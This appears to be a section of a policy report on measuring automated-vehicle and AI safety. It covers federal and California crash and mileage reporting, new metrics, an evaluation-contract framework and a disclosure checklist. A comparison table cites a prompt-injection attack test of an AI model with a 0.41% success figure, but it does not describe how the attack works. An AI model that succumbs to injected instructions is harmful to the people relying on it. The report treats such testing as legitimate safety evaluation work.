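Other defects appear only as a rise in ordinary crashes. Suppose a company's reports go from 20 a month to 40. Its cars are probably no worse than before if its mileage also doubled, but something has probably gone wrong if its mileage stayed the same. NHTSA can ask the company for its mileage, but it must first decide that the 40 reports warrant asking.

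IIHS (2026) made a similar point in its comment to the agency, arguing that better data on crashes and exposure would help to identify defects as well as help researchers. Its requests included:

- monthly mileage by location for each company's whole fleet
- a single, up-to-date record for each crash
- the SAE level in use immediately before impact, in addition to whether automation was on in the previous 30 seconds
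- separate codes for remote driving and remote advice
- codes for the type of damage, and for injuries on the scale that police use
- an end to the redaction of entire crash narratives

The federal crash file fails IIHS's test of good data, which is whether a researcher can download the latest file, run a program and get usable results.

In a June letter, posted on Senator Markey's office website, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal also called for reports of mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, and of incidents without a crash, such as blocked emergency vehicles and traffic violations. NHTSA had already rejected requiring reports of near misses as an extra burden. The senators replied that the agency's description of the order "confirms the problem", because companies advertise safety figures that the regulator lacks the data to check.

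They also want companies to disclose the data and methods behind any safety claim they make in public. This is their narrowest demand, since it would apply only to companies that advertise safety figures. Such disclosure might have revealed sooner that Tesla was comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. But NHTSA told another critic that marketing was outside the scope of its proceeding, so this demand may need a separate rule.

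NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, listed as RIN 2127-AM63. As of May, it had not published a proposal. It said that if it published one, the public might be able to comment on the order's nature and scope, which would reopen the question of mileage.

### California's replacement metrics

California now requires companies to report the mileage that NHTSA declined to collect. The state's rules, adopted in April 2026, cover both testing and deployment, so they include the commercial driving that disengagement reports left out. Companies must also send the state their federal crash reports, and must keep reporting crashes in the same format if NHTSA withdraws its order. Anyone with both the mileage and the crash reports could calculate each company's crash rate in California.

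The state also replaced disengagements with four other counts. The definitions below come mainly from the Assembly committee's briefing, and the schedule comes from California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Metric | What counts | Driving covered | When companies report |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, Level 3 deployment | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |
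| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely | Driverless testing, deployment | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing only | Monthly |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation | All | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

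Police have been able to issue the notices since July 1, 2026. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

Companies report mileage on a separate form, California DMV's *Vehicle Miles Traveled Reporting Template*, which has fields for the miles each vehicle drove in a month or quarter but none for road type, location or software version. Hard braking counts only on faster roads, so a rate based on all miles depends on how much of a fleet's driving is on those roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two fleets each brake hard once per 1,000 miles on faster roads, but one does 80% of its driving there and the other 20%. Their rates over all miles are 0.8 and 0.2 per 1,000 miles, a fourfold difference that has nothing to do with how they brake. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* records the coordinates of each event, so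 outsiders could sort the events by road, but not the miles.

### Which metrics could repeat the old faults

System failures are the metric most likely to repeat the faults of disengagements. According to the California DMV, stakeholders proposed it as a replacement that would leave out routine takeovers. But companies must still judge why a driver took over. Suppose a test car moves too close to a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel. The takeover counts if a sensor failed, but if the software was working as designed and misjudged the gap, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The old rule covered any takeover that safe driving required, whatever the cause, so the new metric could miss bad driving by a learning system that had not malfunctioned.

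California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, tells companies to report every system failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed. This may close one possible loophole. The draft also includes wording for an expanded disengagement report, since abandoned, that would have recorded the software version. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has no field for the software version.

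Immobilized cars affect other road users, but whether a stop counts as an immobilization depends on how it ends. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The committee also notes that the cars completed their trips. On a literal reading of the definition, a stop doesn't count if the car eventually drives on by itself or with advice from a remote assistant, so few of the 1,593 stops might have counted under the new metric. A company could also lower its count by having remote staff advise its cars instead of driving them, even if the cars blocked traffic for just as long. Counting every unplanned stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane would avoid these problems.

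Hard braking leaves the least to a company's judgement, because sensors measure it. It is also relevant to safety. In a study the committee cites, rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022. Hard braking can be the right response, but the form asks what triggered it, so a reader can separate braking for a pedestrian from braking for "no recognized object". The main weakness is that companies report hard braking only during testing, as they did with disengagements.

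A count of notices depends on where police officers are and what they choose to write up. A company that operates downtown at night may receive more notices than a company in a quiet suburb, even if their cars break the law equally often. The committee found no specified penalty for a notice and was unsure what the DMV would do with one. A notice could still be valuable as a warning about a particular behaviour, and 23 notices for passing school buses would be hard to ignore.

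California's rules may not last. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters have promised legal action, and state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. NHTSA says that one principle of its policy is to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If federal rules displaced California's without requiring companies to report mileage, outsiders would again have to rely on the figures companies volunteer.

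### Incident reports for AI models

Laws on AI incidents have the same gap as the federal crash order. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. Each report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither provision requires a count of the tasks the model performed or the transcripts the developer searched.

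Comparing years requires exposure data, which an urgent warning can omit. Developers could submit these data in a separate periodic return, so that collecting them would not delay incident reports. For incidents found in a search, the return should give the number of transcripts searched and how the developer selected them, as Anthropic did for its July review.

### The RAVE checklist and the evaluation contract

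Researchers have also proposed standards for calculating the rates. The 2025 RAVE checklist gives recommendations for retrospective studies of automated fleets' crashes. According to Lin and colleagues, these include matching crash outcomes with exposure and accounting for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain. The Waymo and IIHS comparisons largely do this, except that neither fully adjusts for operating conditions.

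Researchers from both organisations helped write the checklist, which may partly explain why their methods are so similar. Following the checklist is therefore not independent proof that Waymo's method is right.

Lin and colleagues propose a broader standard, which they call an evaluation contract. It is a statement of what must be true before operating data can support a comparison, and it could apply to any deployed AI system. Take the claim that company A's robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than company B's on the streets of Austin. The contract has five requirements:

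1. **Construct.** Define the capability and check that the count represents it. Here that means counting injury crashes, not takeovers.
2. **Exposure.** State the opportunity for the event to occur, such as rider-only miles over the same months.
3. **Domain.** State where the claim applies. A result from Austin's streets would not cover freeways or Dallas.
4. **Capture.** Document how each company learns of injuries and classifies them, including whether it updates a report when someone later goes to hospital.
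5. **Governance.** State who chose the comparison, who can see the data and how independent the evaluators are.

Evaluators should decide what evidence a claim needs before looking at what data a company has. Lin and colleagues also want developers to plan this before deployment, because some exposure data cannot be recovered later. If a company didn't record which miles its cars drove in rain, it may never be able to calculate a crash rate for rain.

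They accept that a company often has to help evaluate its own system, since it holds the best data. Independent replication, outside audits and controlled access to data can reduce the conflict of interest. They acknowledge that the contract is still only a concept. It sets no threshold for how closely two fleets' conditions must match, so two evaluators could apply it to the same figures and disagree. Its five requirements also don't explicitly cover software versions or statistical uncertainty.

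### A minimum disclosure list

With those two additions, the requirements can be turned into a list of what a company or researcher should publish beside a safety figure:

1. **Event definition:** the exact threshold for counting an event, for the system and for the comparison group.
2. **Attribution window:** how recently the system must have been active, and how many events a longer window would add.
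3. **Capture method:** how events enter the count, with an estimate of how many it misses or wrongly includes.
4. **Exposure by condition:** miles by place and type of road, steps by task, or attempts by setting.
5. **Comparison group:** who or what is in it, and how the publisher calculated its rate.
6. **System version:** events and exposure for each major version.
7. **Uncertainty:** the number of events, the total exposure and a confidence interval.
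8. **Data access:** files that let outsiders repeat the calculation, or an independent auditor who has done so.

The table applies the list to Tesla's FSD report, Waymo's hub, the CRAX suite of simulated robot tasks and Anthropic's prompt-injection test of Claude Fable 5, as Digital Applied summarised it.

| Item | Tesla's FSD report | Waymo's hub | CRAX | Fable 5 attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
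| Event definition | Clear for Tesla's cars, but the US average counts different crashes | Clear for both sides | Clear, but varies by task | Unclear whether 0.41% counts attempts or scenarios |
| Attribution window | 5 seconds, with no results for longer windows | Matters little without a driver | Not needed | Not needed |
| Capture method | Telemetry, with an unknown share of crashes missing | Federal reports, with a correction for unreported human injuries | Simulator records every step | Anthropic's own judge |
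| Exposure by condition | Highway and other roads | City and small area | Steps per task | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Comparison group | US drivers and two groups of manually driven Teslas | Local human drivers | Other algorithms on the same task | Opus 4.8 |
| System version | Combined | Combined | Depends on code and settings | Named model |
| Uncertainty | Outsiders can estimate it from totals | Outsiders can calculate it from crash counts | Ten training runs per algorithm | Percentage only |
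| Data access | No files comparable to Waymo's | Crash, mileage and benchmark files | Others can run the tasks | Anthropic ran the test |

Waymo discloses more than Tesla, but its largest omission is the system version. Publishing injury crashes and miles for each major release would help answer Koopman's objection that miles driven on old software may not show how safe new software is. Tesla also omits the version, but it should first calculate the US average from airbag crashes. It could also publish its crash count for a 30-second window beside the five-second count, to show how much safer the shorter window makes FSD look.

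CRAX is strong on capture and uncertainty because the researchers control the simulator. A user would mainly need each algorithm's settings and its cost both during and after training. The attack test needs a count of successes and a clear unit, which could be stated in one sentence.

Breaking down total mileage by even one factor can allow comparisons that the total alone does not. According to the Assembly committee, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, so about 47% of the miles were without passengers. In IIHS's study, 48% of Waymo's crashed cars were empty. The periods and cities differ, but the similarity suggests that Waymo's cars crash about as often per mile with passengers as without them.

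Full disclosure would not make every pair of figures comparable. If Tesla and Waymo both published all eight items, Tesla's rate would still describe software with a supervising driver, and Waymo's would describe software without one. But readers could see that difference and avoid ranking the two.

### Burden and trade secrets

NHTSA's concern about the reporting burden is weakest for total mileage. The agency estimates that a crash report takes two hours and that all reporting under the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It expects 67 companies to report on automated driving systems. If each also spent two hours a month on a mileage return, the total would rise by 1,608 hours a year, or 24 hours per company. IIHS suggested a shorter procedure for minor crashes. If it halved the time for the 2,615 monthly crash reports that NHTSA expects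 each year, it would save 2,615 hours, more than the mileage returns would add.

A company that already tracks every car should need less than the estimated two hours, but the work would increase with the amount of detail required. A robotaxi operator can easily calculate mileage by city. To calculate mileage by weather or traffic, it must combine its driving records with other data, and NHTSA has a reasonable case against requiring that for every trip.

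Reporting is harder still for Level 2 systems, because some manufacturers don't collect the necessary data. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. It had systems for monitoring how BlueCruise performed, but hadn't designed them to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that can monitor their cars to have a duty to identify crashes, which could require new equipment or software. Requiring them to state how they learn of crashes would cost almost nothing, and readers would then know not to mistake a low count for a safe system.

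The trade-secret objection is stronger for some items than for others. Under the federal order, companies may claim confidentiality for the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. Two of these bear directly on the disclosure list. NHTSA reviews companies' claims, but says the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information. Senator Markey's office says Tesla is the only company that regularly uses such claims to redact details of its crashes. If so, its competitors evidently can operate without that much secrecy.

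Companies could publish crashes and miles for each major software release without revealing anything about the software, by labeling the releases A, B and C. Monthly mileage by city might reveal a small company's expansion plans or how intensively it uses its cars, but publishing it a few months late would make it less useful to competitors. Waymo already publishes mileage by city and still leads the American market in driverless miles. Where details really are secret, an auditor could check them without publishing them.

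### Gaming and false confidence

Companies will try to improve whatever figures a regulator standardises, and some will find ways to do so without making their cars safer. A developer could reduce its hard-braking count by programming cars to brake at just under 5 m/s², which might make them stop too late. Reporting collisions alongside hard braking would help to reveal this. Reporting exposure by condition would also make it harder to improve an overall rate by moving cars to easier roads.

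If the disclosure list requires companies to report by version, a company could rename its software every month so that no version has enough crashes to look bad. Also publishing the rate pooled across all versions would make renaming less useful. A regulator could also define a major version by changes to the software or to where it may drive, rather than let the company decide.

A standard figure could also give people too much confidence in small differences. Suppose ten companies have equally safe cars that average one injury crash per million miles, and each drives a million miles in a year. Each has a 37% chance of having no such crashes, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will have none. A newspaper would probably call that company the safest. Printing the confidence interval beside each rate would help, and a regulator could decline to publish a rate until a company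 had driven far enough.

This is the best reason for NHTSA to avoid a scorecard, and California's experience with disengagement rankings supports it. But withholding mileage hasn't stopped people from calculating rates. If mileage had been reported, Mengesha and colleagues would not have had to guess how far the industry's cars drove.
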